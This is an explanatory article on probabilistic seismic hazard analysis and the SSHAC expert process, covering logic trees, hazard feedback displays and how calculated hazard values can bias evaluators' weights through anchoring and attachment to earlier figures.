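# How Hazard Feedback Can Bias Expert Evaluators, and the Safeguards Against It

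## How experts build a seismic hazard model

Probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA) calculates how often earthquake shaking at a particular place will exceed each of a range of levels. Engineers and regulators use the results to design nuclear power plants, large dams and other structures whose failure would do great harm, and to check the safety of existing ones. The basic arithmetic goes back to a 1968 paper by the engineer Allin Cornell, and few specialists dispute it. The inputs are more open to dispute, because large earthquakes are rare at most sites and the evidence can be interpreted in several ways. A PSHA for an important facility therefore depends heavily on the judgement of geologists, seismologists and engineers.

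While these experts are still working, analysts show them what their provisional judgements imply for the calculated hazard. The experts learn from this hazard feedback which questions deserve their effort. But the feedback can also show them a number they expected or would prefer, which can bias their next judgements. How this can happen and what study leaders can do about it depend on how the experts build the model.

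### What the calculation produces

A PSHA needs two inputs, as Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs*, explain. Seismic source characterisation describes where earthquakes occur around the site, how often, and how large they are. Ground-motion characterisation describes how strongly each of those earthquakes would shake the site, given its magnitude and distance. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, combine the two in an equation that, with slightly simplified notation, reads:

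$$\lambda(a) = \sum_i \nu_i \iint P(A > a \mid m, r)\, f_i(r \mid m)\, f_i(m)\, dr\, dm$$

Here $\lambda(a)$ is the annual frequency of exceedance, the expected number of times a year that the ground motion $A$ at the site exceeds the level $a$. The sum runs over all earthquake sources, such as faults or broader zones. For source $i$, $\nu_i$ is the number of earthquakes a year above some minimum magnitude, often about 5. The functions $f_i$ give the relative frequency of different magnitudes $m$ and distances $r$. The term $P(A > a \mid m, r)$ is the fraction of earthquakes of that magnitude and distance that shake the site harder than $a$. The formula multiplies each source's annual number of earthquakes by the fraction of them that exceed $a$, then adds up the results.

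Repeating the sum for many values of $a$ gives a hazard curve, a plot of annual frequency of exceedance against level of ground motion. The curve slopes downwards because stronger shaking is rarer. Designers often start from a frequency, such as 1 in 10,000 a year, and read off the corresponding ground motion. If earthquakes occur independently of one another, the chance of at least one exceedance in $t$ years is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the annual frequency of exceedance, so a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year means a chance of about 0.5% over fifty years.

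Two earthquakes of the same magnitude and at the same distance will not shake a site equally. Specialists call this random variability "aleatory", and the equation already includes it as a spread of ground motions around the ground-motion model's prediction. "Epistemic" uncertainty is lack of knowledge, such as not knowing which ground-motion model is right for the region or how large an earthquake a given fault can produce. Budnitz and colleagues separate the two with a thought experiment. If analysts had thousands of years of earthquake records from the region and the site, their lack of knowledge would shrink almost to nothing, but they still could not predict how hard the strongest shaking of the coming year would be.

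The 1997 report acknowledges that the border between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty is somewhat arbitrary. The National Academies panel that reviewed the report went further. In its *Summary and Conclusions*, the panel questioned how much the distinction helps people who use the results, partly because the amount of epistemic uncertainty depends on the type of model the analyst chooses.

### Logic trees and their weights

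Experts represent their lack of knowledge with a logic tree, a branching set of alternative models and parameter values. They give each branch a weight, and the weights at each fork add up to one.

A small invented case shows the arithmetic. A site has a single earthquake source, which produces one earthquake above the minimum magnitude every fifty years. The experts think two ground-motion models defensible. Under model A, one in 400 of those earthquakes shakes the site harder than 0.30 g (g is the acceleration due to gravity), so the annual frequency of exceedance is 0.5 in 10,000. Under model B it is one in 80, which makes 2.5 in 10,000. The experts give A a weight of 0.6 and B a weight of 0.4. The mean hazard is then

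$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 2.5 = 1.3 \text{ in } 10{,}000.$$

The weights of 0.6 and 0.4 are the experts' judgements about how far the evidence supports each model, not measurements, and the result is sensitive to them. If the experts had chosen 0.7 and 0.3, the mean would have been 1.1 in 10,000 instead of 1.3, with the same data and models. Model B contributes 1.0 of the 1.3, although it has the smaller weight.

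Real logic trees have many forks, for sources as well as ground motion, and Hanks and colleagues report that the number of possible paths in past studies reached about 10<sup>20</sup>. They also point out that weights can mean different things. For Yucca Mountain, the planned radioactive-waste repository in Nevada, experts estimated the ground motion for each of a series of specified earthquakes, and their weights could reasonably count as probabilities. In PEGASOS, a study for Swiss nuclear plants, experts weighted whole models by scientific merit, which was much easier to do and to follow but made the weights more subjective. The hazard calculation treats both kinds of weight as probabilities.

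### Why the SSHAC process arose

In the 1980s two organisations calculated the seismic hazard at nuclear sites in the eastern United States. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), covered the 69 sites with operating plants. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) covered most of the same sites. Both used many experts. Livermore questioned its experts individually about earthquake sources and ground motion, then combined their answers. EPRI put its geoscientists into teams to answer the source questions, while its own analysts handled ground motion with a weighted combination of models.

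For most sites, the two mean hazard curves differed significantly, but the medians were much closer. The invented tree above shows how this can happen. Its median is 0.5 in 10,000 because model A holds more than half the weight, but a minority branch with a high value raises the mean to 1.3 in 10,000. The sponsors of the 1997 report had a similar worry that, in real studies, strict equal weighting of experts could let a single outlying view drive the final hazard.

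The disagreement affected policy, and several years of comparison did not resolve it. In 1993 the NRC, the US Department of Energy and EPRI set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). The process it recommended is also called SSHAC. The abstract of the committee's report attributes differences between hazard studies to procedure "rather than technical differences". Budnitz and colleagues are more cautious in the history inside the report, where they write that no completely satisfactory explanation of the Livermore and EPRI results ever emerged, though specialists strongly felt that procedure was an important part of it. The committee decided against a forensic search for past errors. The National Academies panel had urged it to document how it drew its lessons from earlier studies, but found that the final report did not give the details.

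The diagnosis is the opinion of very experienced practitioners, and nobody has shown that it is correct. It is still plausible, because when competent people reach different answers from much the same data, the way their judgements were collected and combined is an obvious possible cause.

### What the experts are trying to capture

NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) sets every SSHAC study the same goal of capturing the centre, body and range of technically defensible interpretations. The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is the distribution's upper and lower limits. Under the guidelines, experts do not have to include every proposed model. They should leave out any model they find indefensible and document why, rather than keep it at a token weight to look inclusive.

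The 1997 report had instead framed the goal as finding the views that the wider body of specialists would hold if they had all seen the same data and taken part in the same discussions. It called this hypothetical group the "informed technical community". The National Academies panel was not sure that any group of experts could assess that community's views. Hanks and colleagues accept that the only way to verify success would be to repeat the whole study with different people, which no one had done.

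Even with the new wording, the NRC states that no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the centre, body and range. Confidence has to come from how faithfully the participants followed the process, and from the reviewers who watched them. This is a large part of why bias matters. If an expert's weight drifted towards a convenient hazard value, it would look much like an honest weight in the finished logic tree.

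### Roles and study levels

The SSHAC process gives each participant a defined role. The sponsor, often the plant's owner, pays for the study and owns its products, but should not intervene in the technical work. Resource experts present data they know well, including all its limitations, but do not say what it means for the hazard. Proponent experts argue for a particular model and defend it under questioning.

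Evaluators are responsible for the weights in the logic tree. They must consider all the available data and models impartially, including any they developed, and then help build the tree. An evaluator may openly act as a proponent of a model for part of a workshop, but must then return to being impartial. In a Level 3 study, the most common kind for nuclear plants, evaluators work in technical integration teams, usually one for earthquake sources and another for ground motion. A technical integrator leads each team, runs its meetings, watches for signs of bias, and must ensure that the whole team accepts intellectual ownership of the final model.

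A hazard analyst calculates hazard results from the logic trees, both during the study and at the end. The peer review panel follows the study from the project plan to the final report, and reviews both the process and the technical reasoning. The panel judges whether the evaluators have justified their weights, not whether its members would have chosen the same ones. The study is complete only when the panel has confirmed in a closure letter that the weights are justified.

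SSHAC studies come in four levels, which share the same goal and differ mainly in the number of people and how much they interact.

| Level | Who builds the model | Contact with outside experts | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small team, about two people | Little or none | At least two reviewers, who comment during the work |
| 2 | A small team, sometimes one for each input | The team consults resource and proponent experts individually | As Level 1, plus comments on a preliminary model |
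| 3 | Technical integration teams, typically of more than five people, each producing one logic tree | Resource and proponent experts attend workshops | Ideally five reviewers, who attend the workshops |
| 4 | Several experts or small teams, each producing its own logic tree | As Level 3 | As Level 3 |

At Level 4, a technical facilitator/integrator questions the evaluators, helps them form their models, and combines the separate trees, usually with equal weights. Cost and effort increase most between Levels 2 and 3. The NRC considers Levels 3 and 4 equally good grounds for a regulator's confidence, and Level 3 is less burdensome. After the 2011 Fukushima Dai-ichi disaster in Japan, the NRC asked American operators to re-evaluate their seismic hazard, and by 2018 every nuclear power plant in the United States had a Level 3 study to draw on.

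### From evaluation to a final model

The work has two main phases. In the evaluation phase, the evaluators gather the wider technical community's data, models and methods that could apply to the site, and judge the quality and relevance of each. In the integration phase, they build the logic tree. They can rarely just pick published models and assign weights, because source models for the exact location hardly ever exist, and ground-motion models from elsewhere usually need so much adjustment that they become new models. The evaluators build everything twice, first as a preliminary model and then as the final one, after they have seen the preliminary model's implications and heard criticism of it.

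Most of this happens in closed working meetings, but Level 3 and 4 studies also require at least three workshops. At Workshop 1, the participants identify the issues that matter most to the hazard and the data available to address them. At Workshop 2, proponents of alternative models debate and defend them before the evaluators. At Workshop 3, the evaluators receive feedback on their preliminary model from the hazard calculations and from the peer review panel, whose members can now challenge the evaluators directly.

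In classical expert elicitation, by contrast, an elicitor asks knowledgeable people narrowly defined questions and records their answers as probabilities or distributions. The experts provide independent estimates and do not build a model together. Hanks and colleagues describe the underlying philosophy as the view that the probabilities already exist in the experts' minds and the elicitor's job is to extract them. They want practitioners to stop using the term "expert elicitation" for the SSHAC process. However, the 2018 guidance still calls the process a structured approach to "eliciting the judgments of experts".

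The SSHAC process differs from classical expert elicitation in more than name. SSHAC evaluators are supposed to learn from the data, the proponents and one another, and to change their models as they do. Classical elicitation keeps experts apart, partly so that their answers are independent. The SSHAC process gives up some of that independence so that judgements are better informed. As a result, anything evaluators see during a study can change their weights, including the calculated hazard if they are shown it.

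## What hazard feedback shows and what it is for

The NRC's 2012 *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* defines feedback as information that gives evaluators a perspective on their work and helps them make later judgements. Hazard feedback is the part that comes from calculation, namely hazard results for the preliminary model and sensitivity analyses, which show how much a result changes when one input or branch changes.

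Peer feedback comes from other evaluators. Hanks and colleagues describe a workshop in Level 4 studies at which evaluators compare their preliminary models and how well each one fits the data. This comparison is separate from the later discussion of hazard sensitivity. The peer review panel also asks questions.

A hazard result shows evaluators only what follows from judgements they have already made, which limits what they can properly do with it. It differs from a colleague's observation that a model misses the recorded ground motions, which is evidence about the model, and from a reviewer's question about why a weight is 0.6, which calls for a justification that the evaluator should already have.

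### How to read the main displays

According to NRC's 2018 guidance, the most common display is a set of hazard curves, one for each earthquake source and one for their total. Suppose a site lies inside a zone of frequent moderate earthquakes, with a major fault some distance away. At 0.10 g, the zone might contribute 30 exceedances in 10,000 years and the fault 10. At 0.40 g, the zone might contribute 0.2 and the fault 0.8. The fault would account for a quarter of the hazard at the weaker shaking of 0.10 g but four-fifths at 0.40 g, where the total is 1 exceedance in 10,000 years, the frequency that matters to a nuclear plant.

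Deaggregation splits the hazard at one level of ground motion into bins of magnitude and distance. Each bin's share is its annual frequency divided by the total. Many plots add a third dimension, epsilon, the number of standard deviations by which the shaking exceeds the ground-motion model's median prediction. The 2012 guidance calls deaggregation "little more than a book-keeping exercise", because the hazard calculation has already added up these contributions. A deaggregation plot is still useful to the ground-motion team because it shows whether the site's hazard comes from magnitudes where the models agree. For example, NRC compares a set of models for western North America that agree closely at magnitudes 6 and 7, where recordings are plentiful, and diverge at magnitudes 5 and 8.

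The remaining displays concern the logic tree, and the invented site with two ground-motion models, A and B, can illustrate them. The experts are now also unsure how often earthquakes occur there. They give equal weight to one and to three earthquakes a century, which keeps the average at one every fifty years. The table gives the annual frequency of exceeding 0.30 g, in units of 1 in 10,000.

| | Model A (weight 0.6) | Model B (weight 0.4) | Weighted mean |
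|---|---|---|---|
| One earthquake a century (weight 0.5) | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.65 |
| Three earthquakes a century (weight 0.5) | 0.75 | 3.75 | 1.95 |
| Weighted mean | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

To draw a hazard curve conditional on one branch, the analyst gives that branch all the weight at its fork and leaves the weights at the other forks unchanged. In the bottom row of the table, the hazard at 0.30 g is 0.5 conditional on model A and 2.5 conditional on model B. The full display includes these values for every level of ground motion. The choice of branch matters at levels where the curves are far apart and makes no difference to the mean where they meet. The 2018 guidance gives an example from a subduction zone, where one tectonic plate sinks beneath another. It plots one curve for a ground-motion model suited to the area in front of the volcanic arc, one for a model suited to the area behind it,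 and a dashed line for their weighted combination.

A tornado plot puts many such comparisons on one page. Each input has a horizontal bar, and the longest bars are usually at the top, which makes the plot look like a tornado. In the invented case, the bar for the ground-motion model would run from 0.5 to 2.5 and the bar for the earthquake rate from 0.65 to 1.95. Details vary between studies. When experts updated a study of volcanic hazard at Yucca Mountain, the analysts set every input to its middle value and moved one input at a time from its lowest value to its highest. A separate bar at the top showed the 5th to 95th percentiles when all the inputs varied together.

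The length of a bar in a tornado plot depends on how far apart the branches are, so a branch with a tiny weight can make a bar very long. The 2018 guidance includes a tornado plot that addresses this by sizing each branch's symbol according to its weight.

Shares of variance take the weights into account directly. One way to calculate the share for a fork is to find the mean hazard conditional on each of its branches, take the weighted variance of those means, and divide by the variance of the whole tree:

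$$\text{share} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(E[\lambda \mid \text{branch}]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(\lambda)}$$

The four combinations in the table have a total variance of about 1.62. The ground-motion fork accounts for 0.96 of this, or 59%, and the earthquake rate for 0.42, or 26%. The other 15% comes from the interaction between the two forks, because model B multiplies the effect of a high earthquake rate. If the experts cut model B's weight to 0.01, the ground-motion bar in the tornado plot would stay the same length, but that fork's share of the variance would fall to about 34% and the earthquake rate's share would rise to about 58%. A team that wants to know which uncertainty contributes most should therefore look at the variance as well as the bars. NRC's example gives the shares at frequencies from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million a year, since the main source of uncertainty can change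 along the hazard curve.

Feedback also includes intermediate results, which analysts can calculate from part of the model before they calculate the hazard. Earthquake recurrence rates are the main example. In the Yucca Mountain update, analysts gave one expert two maps of where future volcanic events were likely. One map spread each past event's influence over 5 km and the other over 10 km, and both marked the past events. In PEGASOS, the four source teams saw maps of the rates of magnitude 6 and larger earthquakes that each team's model predicted. NRC explains that such comparisons should make experts examine why they disagree, and that consensus is not the aim.

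Hanks and colleagues list similar displays that compare a model with data, such as predicted earthquake rates beside observed ones and ground-motion models beside recorded shaking. These comparisons can give evaluators new reasons to doubt a model, because the observations do not come from it.

### Directing effort to what matters

The 2018 guidance limits feedback to helping evaluators set priorities as they finish their models. They should start with the inputs to which the hazard is most sensitive and the uncertainties that contribute most to the hazard's uncertainty. NRC rules out using feedback for "artificially truncating or otherwise limiting" the models, and no expert has to change an assessment because of the feedback discussions.

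Specialists need this help because they can know a field well without knowing which parts of it drive the hazard. Hanks and colleagues observe that an authority on ground motion may not be well versed in what matters in a hazard calculation. They add that many ground-motion experts have no intuitive feel for the important questions about earthquake sources, and vice versa. The NRC has similarly found that technical experts at first workshops are usually eager to discuss data but often need to be steered towards the data that bear on the hazard.

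The reason is partly mathematical. Suppose a regulator is interested in the level of shaking exceeded with an annual frequency of 1 in 10,000. If a site's only source produces an earthquake every 50 years, one in 200 of those earthquakes would exceed that level. Assuming the usual bell-shaped distribution for the logarithm of ground motion, the level is about 2.6 standard deviations above the median. At a second site, whose only source produces an earthquake every 2,000 years, one in five would exceed the level, which is then only about 0.8 standard deviations above the median. The extreme upper tail of the ground-motion model is therefore critical at the first site but nearly irrelevant at the second. A ground-motion expert cannot tell which case applies without seeing the source model.

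In PEGASOS, the ground-motion experts learned about parts of the source work only late in the project. Hanks and colleagues report that this gave the experts more work and delayed their assessments.

Feedback can also show evaluators which arguments they can drop. NRC's 2012 guidance reports that once a logic tree has more than three or four alternative models, the mean hazard tends to be rather insensitive to their exact weights. A team with that many models gains little from debating whether a weight should be 0.25 or 0.30, and would do better to ask whether it has chosen the right models.

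Low sensitivity is a poor reason to delete a branch. The 2018 guidance warns that a branch with little effect on its own may have a noticeable effect in combination with others, and tells teams to check across the relevant range of vibration frequencies before neglecting any branch. Some projects have removed branches with little effect and redistributed their weights to save computing time. The NRC discourages this because the resulting model may no longer be fully the evaluators' own. However, very large trees take a long time to run, which limits how many sensitivity analyses a project can do.

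### When a hazard result justifies a revision

Suppose the evaluators at the invented site expected a hazard of about 0.8 in 10,000 and the analyst shows them 1.3. If they cut model B's weight from 0.4 to 0.15, the calculation will give exactly 0.8. The case against doing so is short:

1. The calculated hazard is a function of the evaluators' own inputs, meaning their models, parameter values and weights.
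2. A function of the inputs adds no observation about them.
3. The calculated number alone is therefore no reason to change a weight.

The same point follows from the standard rule for changing probabilities. As Zanetti, Chiffi and Petrini (2023), in *Philosophical aspects of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA)*, explain, specialists usually treat branch weights as degrees of belief. Bayes' rule tells them how to update these beliefs after an observation $A$:

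$$P(B_i \mid A) = \frac{P(B_i)\,P(A \mid B_i)}{P(A)}$$

Here $P(B_i)$ is the old weight of branch $i$, and $P(A \mid B_i)$ is the probability of the observation if that branch is correct. An observation shifts weight towards the branches on which it was more likely. But once the evaluators have fixed their inputs, the computer will return 1.3 whether model A or model B describes the ground better. The probability of that output is 1 on every branch, so the weights do not change.

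The second premise can be challenged because it assumes that evaluators already know everything that follows from their inputs, and nobody can foresee the combined effect of thousands of branches. An expert who finds that a model has an implausible consequence may also reasonably trust the model less.

This objection is fair, but its strength depends on why the expert finds the consequence incredible. If the expert has seen evidence that contradicts it, the team should apply that evidence to the relevant part of the model. If the expert remembers a lower figure from an earlier hazard study, that study probably used much of the same data, and counting it again would give those data too much weight. No one has direct experience of how often 1-in-10,000-year shaking occurs, so a hunch about the hazard at that frequency is weak evidence. The plausible range can also be wide. At Yucca Mountain,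 the 5th to 95th percentiles of the estimated peak acceleration at that frequency ran from 0.2 to 0.9 g, according to Rood, Rood and colleagues (2020), in *Earthquake Hazard Uncertainties Improved Using Precariously Balanced Rocks*.

#### Errors and unnoticed implications

A surprising result may mean that someone made a mistake in turning the logic tree into computer input, and NRC notes that complex trees create more opportunities for this. For example, if the curve for three earthquakes a century lies below the curve for one, there is an error, whatever anyone thinks of the hazard. The analyst should check the input files and the code, for example by repeating a sample calculation independently or reproducing a published result. If the analyst finds an error, the team should correct it and accept the resulting hazard. Otherwise, the surprise is not a reason to change a weight. The analyst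 should run the same checks whether or not the result is welcome, because an error can just as easily produce the number that everyone expected.

The calculation may also be correct while the tree contains something its authors never meant to include. NRC's 2012 guidance gives an example involving the Gutenberg–Richter relation, a formula for the annual number $N$ of earthquakes of at least magnitude $m$:

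$$\log_{10} N(m) = a - bm$$

The value of $a$ sets the overall number of earthquakes, and $b$ sets the proportion of small ones to large ones. Suppose two reasonable fits to an earthquake catalogue have $a = 4$ with $b = 1$, and $a = 3.2$ with $b = 0.8$. Each gives one earthquake of magnitude 4 or more a year, in line with the catalogue. The first gives a magnitude 7 every 1,000 years, and the second gives one every 250 years. If the evaluators put $a$ and $b$ at separate forks, the tree will also combine $a = 4$ with $b = 0.8$, which gives about six earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more a year and a magnitude 7 every forty years. It will also combine $a = 3.2$ with $b = 1$, which gives one earthquake of magnitude 4 or more about every six years and a magnitude 7 about every 6,300 years.

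A team might first notice this problem because the hazard looks too high, but the reason to revise the tree is that the mixed combinations do not match the catalogue, which a plot of recurrence rates would show directly. The team should remove both combinations, because the low one is as wrong as the high one, even though nobody would have noticed it by looking for excessive hazard.

#### Finding out where more study pays

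Sensitivity results can legitimately lead to changes in a model by prompting further research. If the choice between models A and B accounts for 59% of the variance, the team has good reason to look for more recordings or to question the models' developers again. The team may then change the weights based on the new evidence.

This justifies working on the question but favours neither answer. Before they see new evidence, the evaluators should expect their future weight for model B to equal their present one on average. If they now give it 0.4 and think a study has an even chance of lowering this to 0.2, they must also think it has an even chance of raising it to 0.6. Evaluators already confident that further work will reduce the hazard should either lower it now and document their reasons, or ask whether they have designed a fair investigation.

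### Testing the hazard against observations

Independent observations can provide evidence about the calculated hazard itself. Suppose a boulder at the invented site has stood for 10,000 years where any shaking above 0.30 g would have toppled it. The earlier tree with a single earthquake rate, one every fifty years, keeps the arithmetic simple. Under model A, such shaking occurs 0.5 times in 10,000 years on average, so the boulder's chance of surviving was $e^{-0.5}$, or about 61%. Under model B, it occurs 2.5 times on average, and the chance was $e^{-2.5}$, or about 8%. Bayes' rule then raises model A's weight from 0.6 to about 0.92, and the mean hazard falls from 1.3 to about 0.7 in 10,000.

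The evaluators who wanted 0.8 would now have a good reason for a figure close to that. The boulder's survival is an observation to which the two models give different probabilities, and the change in the weights follows from those probabilities. The evaluators must apply the rule whichever way it moves the hazard, and they must not have already used the boulder to set the original weights.

Rood and colleagues carried out a test of this kind near the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California. They studied seven precariously balanced rocks on former sea stacks and estimated how likely each was to topple at different levels of shaking. They estimated how long the rocks had been in their fragile positions by measuring beryllium-10, an isotope that builds up in rock exposed to cosmic rays. They then discarded every hazard estimate under which the rocks would have had less than a 5% chance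 of surviving. The mean estimate of the ground motion with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded each year fell by 27%, and the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles narrowed by 49%.

A later study of balanced rocks 15 km from the San Andreas fault had an even larger effect, reducing the estimated 1-in-10,000-year shaking by 65%, according to Imperial College London's *‘Rock recorders’ reveal drastic drop in earthquake hazard forecasts for Los Angeles*. The first author, Anna Rood, said such a large mismatch raised important questions about how well scientists understand earthquake processes.

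These studies show that evidence from outside a hazard model can change its results substantially. They also depend on their own models of the rocks' ages and how easily the rocks topple, and researchers must allow for the possibility that similar rocks nearby have already fallen. A standing rock always favours lower hazard estimates, so a team also needs to look for evidence that could raise the estimate, such as geological traces of past large earthquakes.

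When a test reveals a conflict, the evaluators still have to find out which input is responsible. NRC points out that problems are easier to trace by testing the input models separately than by testing the final hazard. For balanced rocks, most studies have attributed the conflict to the standard deviation in the ground-motion model. Modellers usually estimate it from recordings at many sites, but research has found that shaking at a single site varies less from one earthquake to the next. That finding gives evaluators a reason, supported by its own data, to revise the standard deviation. Agreement between hazard and observation does not prove that the inputs are right, because two errors in a model can cancel out.

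Instrumental records are far too short for a strong test at the frequencies that matter to a nuclear plant. The 2012 guidance cites a calculation that estimating the rate of shaking with a 475-year return period to within 20% would take 12,000 years of recordings at the site. The relative uncertainty in a count of $n$ independent events is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so an uncertainty of 20% requires about 25 exceedances, and 25 times 475 is roughly 12,000. For shaking with a 10,000-year return period, the same precision would take 250,000 years.

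Even pooling records from many sites may not distinguish between rival models. *Testing three seismic hazard models for Italy via multi-site observations* compares three national and European models with about fifty years of records from 143 stations. The models produce different hazard maps but performed comparably in most of the tests. A correct map can also fail to match the shaking in one historical period by chance. Vanneste, Stein and colleagues (2018), in *Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations*, simulated earthquakes using the same parameters as a hazard map. The average of the simulations matched the map, but individual histories scattered widely around it.

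Historical accounts of damage go back further than instrumental records, and seismologists convert them into grades of shaking called intensities. Comparisons of hazard maps with these intensities have led to a dispute over whether the maps are too high. In *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations*, Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues (2024) found that models for California, Japan, Italy, Nepal and France all appeared to predict stronger shaking than people had observed. They traced much of the gap to the equations that convert ground motion into intensity. In *Why Seismic Hazard Models Appear to Overpredict Historical Shaking Observations*, Salditch and Stein (2024) found that these equations can overestimate intensity by as much as one unit, and found no evidence of a systematic problem with hazard mapping. An evaluation team that had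 changed its weights to lower the predicted shaking and match the historical intensities would have been adjusting its model for an error in the conversion.

NRC warns that testing the hazard against historical intensities can also be somewhat circular, because modellers have often used the same records to estimate the sizes and locations of past earthquakes. Leaving the records out of the model would make the test independent but the model poorer. Under the 2012 guidance, tests of the hazard are optional, whereas sensitivity studies and feedback are essential.

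Evaluators can set priorities using relative results, but they need actual ground motions and annual frequencies to compare a model with a balanced rock or a historical record. The NRC recommends showing actual hazard values at Workshop 3 because they can give evaluators extra information for finalising their models, and comparison with observations is one plausible use. Some calculation errors are also visible only in the actual values. If an analyst entered every ground motion in the wrong units, the mistake would cancel out when all the results were divided by a base-case value.

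## How a calculated hazard can bias judgements about models

Actual hazard values help evaluators catch errors and test their models, but they can also influence what evaluators do next. NRC's 2018 guidance warns that quantitative feedback "can allow unintentional biases to occur". It explains that most of these biases come from the way scientists and engineers normally process information, without any intention of changing the result.

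Evaluators can introduce bias by anchoring on an early hazard value, growing attached to their own preliminary model, drifting towards a figure from outside the project, or checking only the results that surprise them.

### Anchoring on an early hazard value

NRC defines anchoring as focusing on a specific number or model and adjusting it too little in light of new information. The idea comes from laboratory research on judgement, where people typically see a number and then estimate the same quantity. Hazard evaluators instead choose models and weights, from which the hazard is calculated. An early hazard value can therefore bias the choice of a weight only if the evaluators have some idea which way that weight moves the hazard. Sensitivity results give them this information. An evaluator who has seen these results and the early hazard value can tell, without any calculation, whether a new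 weight will keep the hazard near the number they remember.

Suppose that before Workshop 1 the analyst runs a rough tree for the invented site, with weights of 0.6 for model A and 0.4 for model B, and shows the team the resulting hazard, 1.3 in 10,000. New recordings then arrive that, on a fair reading, justify weights of 0.2 and 0.8, which would raise the hazard to 2.1 in 10,000. The evaluators feel that this is far from where they started and settle on 0.4 and 0.6, which gives 1.7 in 10,000. Because they have moved visibly in the right direction, they can easily overlook that they made only half the adjustment.

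The team has little reason to stay close to the early hazard value, because the analyst calculated it before the team had evaluated the data. Anchoring on it can make the final hazard too high or too low. If the recordings had favoured model A, the same reluctance to change the early value would have left the hazard too high.

Evaluators can also anchor on things other than hazard. NRC mentions expected values for maximum magnitudes, earthquake recurrence rates and the standard deviation of ground motion, and warns evaluators not to let the views of colleagues or the team's leader constrain them.

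### Attachment to the preliminary model

Evaluators can anchor on a whole model as well as on a number. Building a preliminary model commits them to provisional judgements before they have finished their work. The NRC tells teams to revise this model freely after they receive the feedback.

An expert who has spent weeks writing up the basis for a weight may be reluctant to change it, which is why the guidance advises teams not to document preliminary models in detail. Defending the model in front of the peer review panel at Workshop 3 may have a similar effect. The hazard result may also discourage changes, since a team that is comfortable with the result has less reason to reopen its model.

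The problem is greater for an evaluator who has developed a new ground-motion or source model during the project. NRC's 2012 guidance says that such developers need enough time after completing the model before they can judge it objectively alongside competing models.

A close parallel comes from oil and gas exploration. *Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts* (Whitehead and Curtis, 2022) describes an experiment by Rankey and Mitchell (2003). Six experts used seismic data and two wells to mark where they thought the top of the reservoir lay in a buried reef in western Canada. They then received geological information and data from six more wells, and repeated the task. They made minimal changes, and two made none.

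Whitehead and Curtis interpret this as the experts anchoring too strongly on their first estimates. The experts had disagreed widely about some parts of the section, so they could not all have been right the first time. However, the new data may have agreed with some of the original interpretations, and six people are a small sample. The review also cites later work by Alcalde and colleagues, who found no sign that interpreters reassessed a conceptual model when given conflicting data. Neither experiment involved a hazard calculation, so they support the general idea that people become attached to a first interpretation, but do not show how much a hazard result adds to that attachment.

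### Pull towards an outside figure

Some reference values exist before the project starts. NRC lists earlier hazard studies of the same site, estimates for the surrounding region or a nearby site, and the certified design spectrum of a reactor that the sponsor has already chosen. A design spectrum specifies the strength of shaking to design for at each vibration frequency. If the site's hazard exceeds the reactor's certified spectrum, the sponsor may face expensive changes.

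Evaluators often understand these consequences because they have worked on other projects where the result affected a design or a safety case. They may also have a sense of whether a site "should" have a high or low hazard. Once they see their calculated values, they can compare them with the outside figure, and NRC expects attention to focus on the gap.

The invented site shows how little it can take to close the gap. Suppose the sponsor has chosen a reactor certified for 0.30 g, and the regulator wants the design to cover shaking with an annual frequency of exceedance of 1 in 10,000. The preliminary model gives 1.3 in 10,000 at 0.30 g, so the reactor falls short. If the evaluators raise model A's weight from 0.60 to 0.75, the mean becomes

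$$0.75 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 2.5 = 1.0 \text{ in } 10{,}000,$$

and the reactor exactly meets the requirement.

Evidence could rarely rule out such a shift. Raising the weight on model A from 0.60 to 0.75 doubles its odds, from 1.5:1 to 3:1. By Bayes' rule, an observation twice as probable under A as under B would have the same effect. The standing boulder in the earlier example was more than seven times as probable under A. Most technical arguments about ground-motion models don't include a probability, and few experts could say whether a particular argument justified doubling the odds. A reviewer who had accepted 0.60 would have trouble showing that 0.75 was indefensible.

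Larger trees need even smaller shifts. Suppose a tree has three forks like this one, their effects on the hazard multiply, and the overall mean is again 1.3 in 10,000. Raising the weight of the lower branch from 0.60 to about 0.65 at all three forks would lower the mean to 1.0 in 10,000.

#### Loyalty to earlier estimates

*Earthquake hazard and risk analysis for natural and induced seismicity* (Bommer, 2022) recounts two disputes that show how strongly people can hold on to an earlier figure. Bommer co-wrote NRC's 2018 guidance and defends PSHA, so his account is not neutral, but it includes relevant technical details.

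The PEGASOS study in Switzerland produced hazard estimates well above those from a study in the 1980s, and a representative of one of the nuclear plants led a long campaign against them. Bommer reports that specialists could reproduce the older hazard curve only by leaving out the random variability of ground motion. When they included it, the old model's median curve was slightly higher than the PEGASOS curve. An evaluator who had checked the new model against the 1980s curve would have been guided towards an incorrect result.

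The mean hazard from PEGASOS was still higher than the corrected mean from the 1980s because its model included more epistemic uncertainty. Bommer attributes much of the difference to overoptimism in the earlier study, but says some of the uncertainty in PEGASOS was avoidable because the project had decided not to collect new data.

Geologists working on the expansion of the Panama Canal identified an active fault close to the new Pacific locks. Including it and other newly identified faults raised the estimated peak acceleration with a 2,500-year return period from 0.40 g to 1.02 g. Many Panamanians believed that their country had no destructive earthquakes, and some people at the canal authority were reluctant to accept the result. A later paper reported no sign of the fault in the excavations for the locks' approach channel, but Bommer thinks the evidence from many other places is compelling.

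In both disputes, the resistance Bommer describes came after the experts had produced their results. The cases show that people with a stake in an outside figure can be strongly attached to it, but not that any evaluator changed a weight to match such a figure. If the old curve influenced the PEGASOS evaluators, the effect was too weak to make their results match it.

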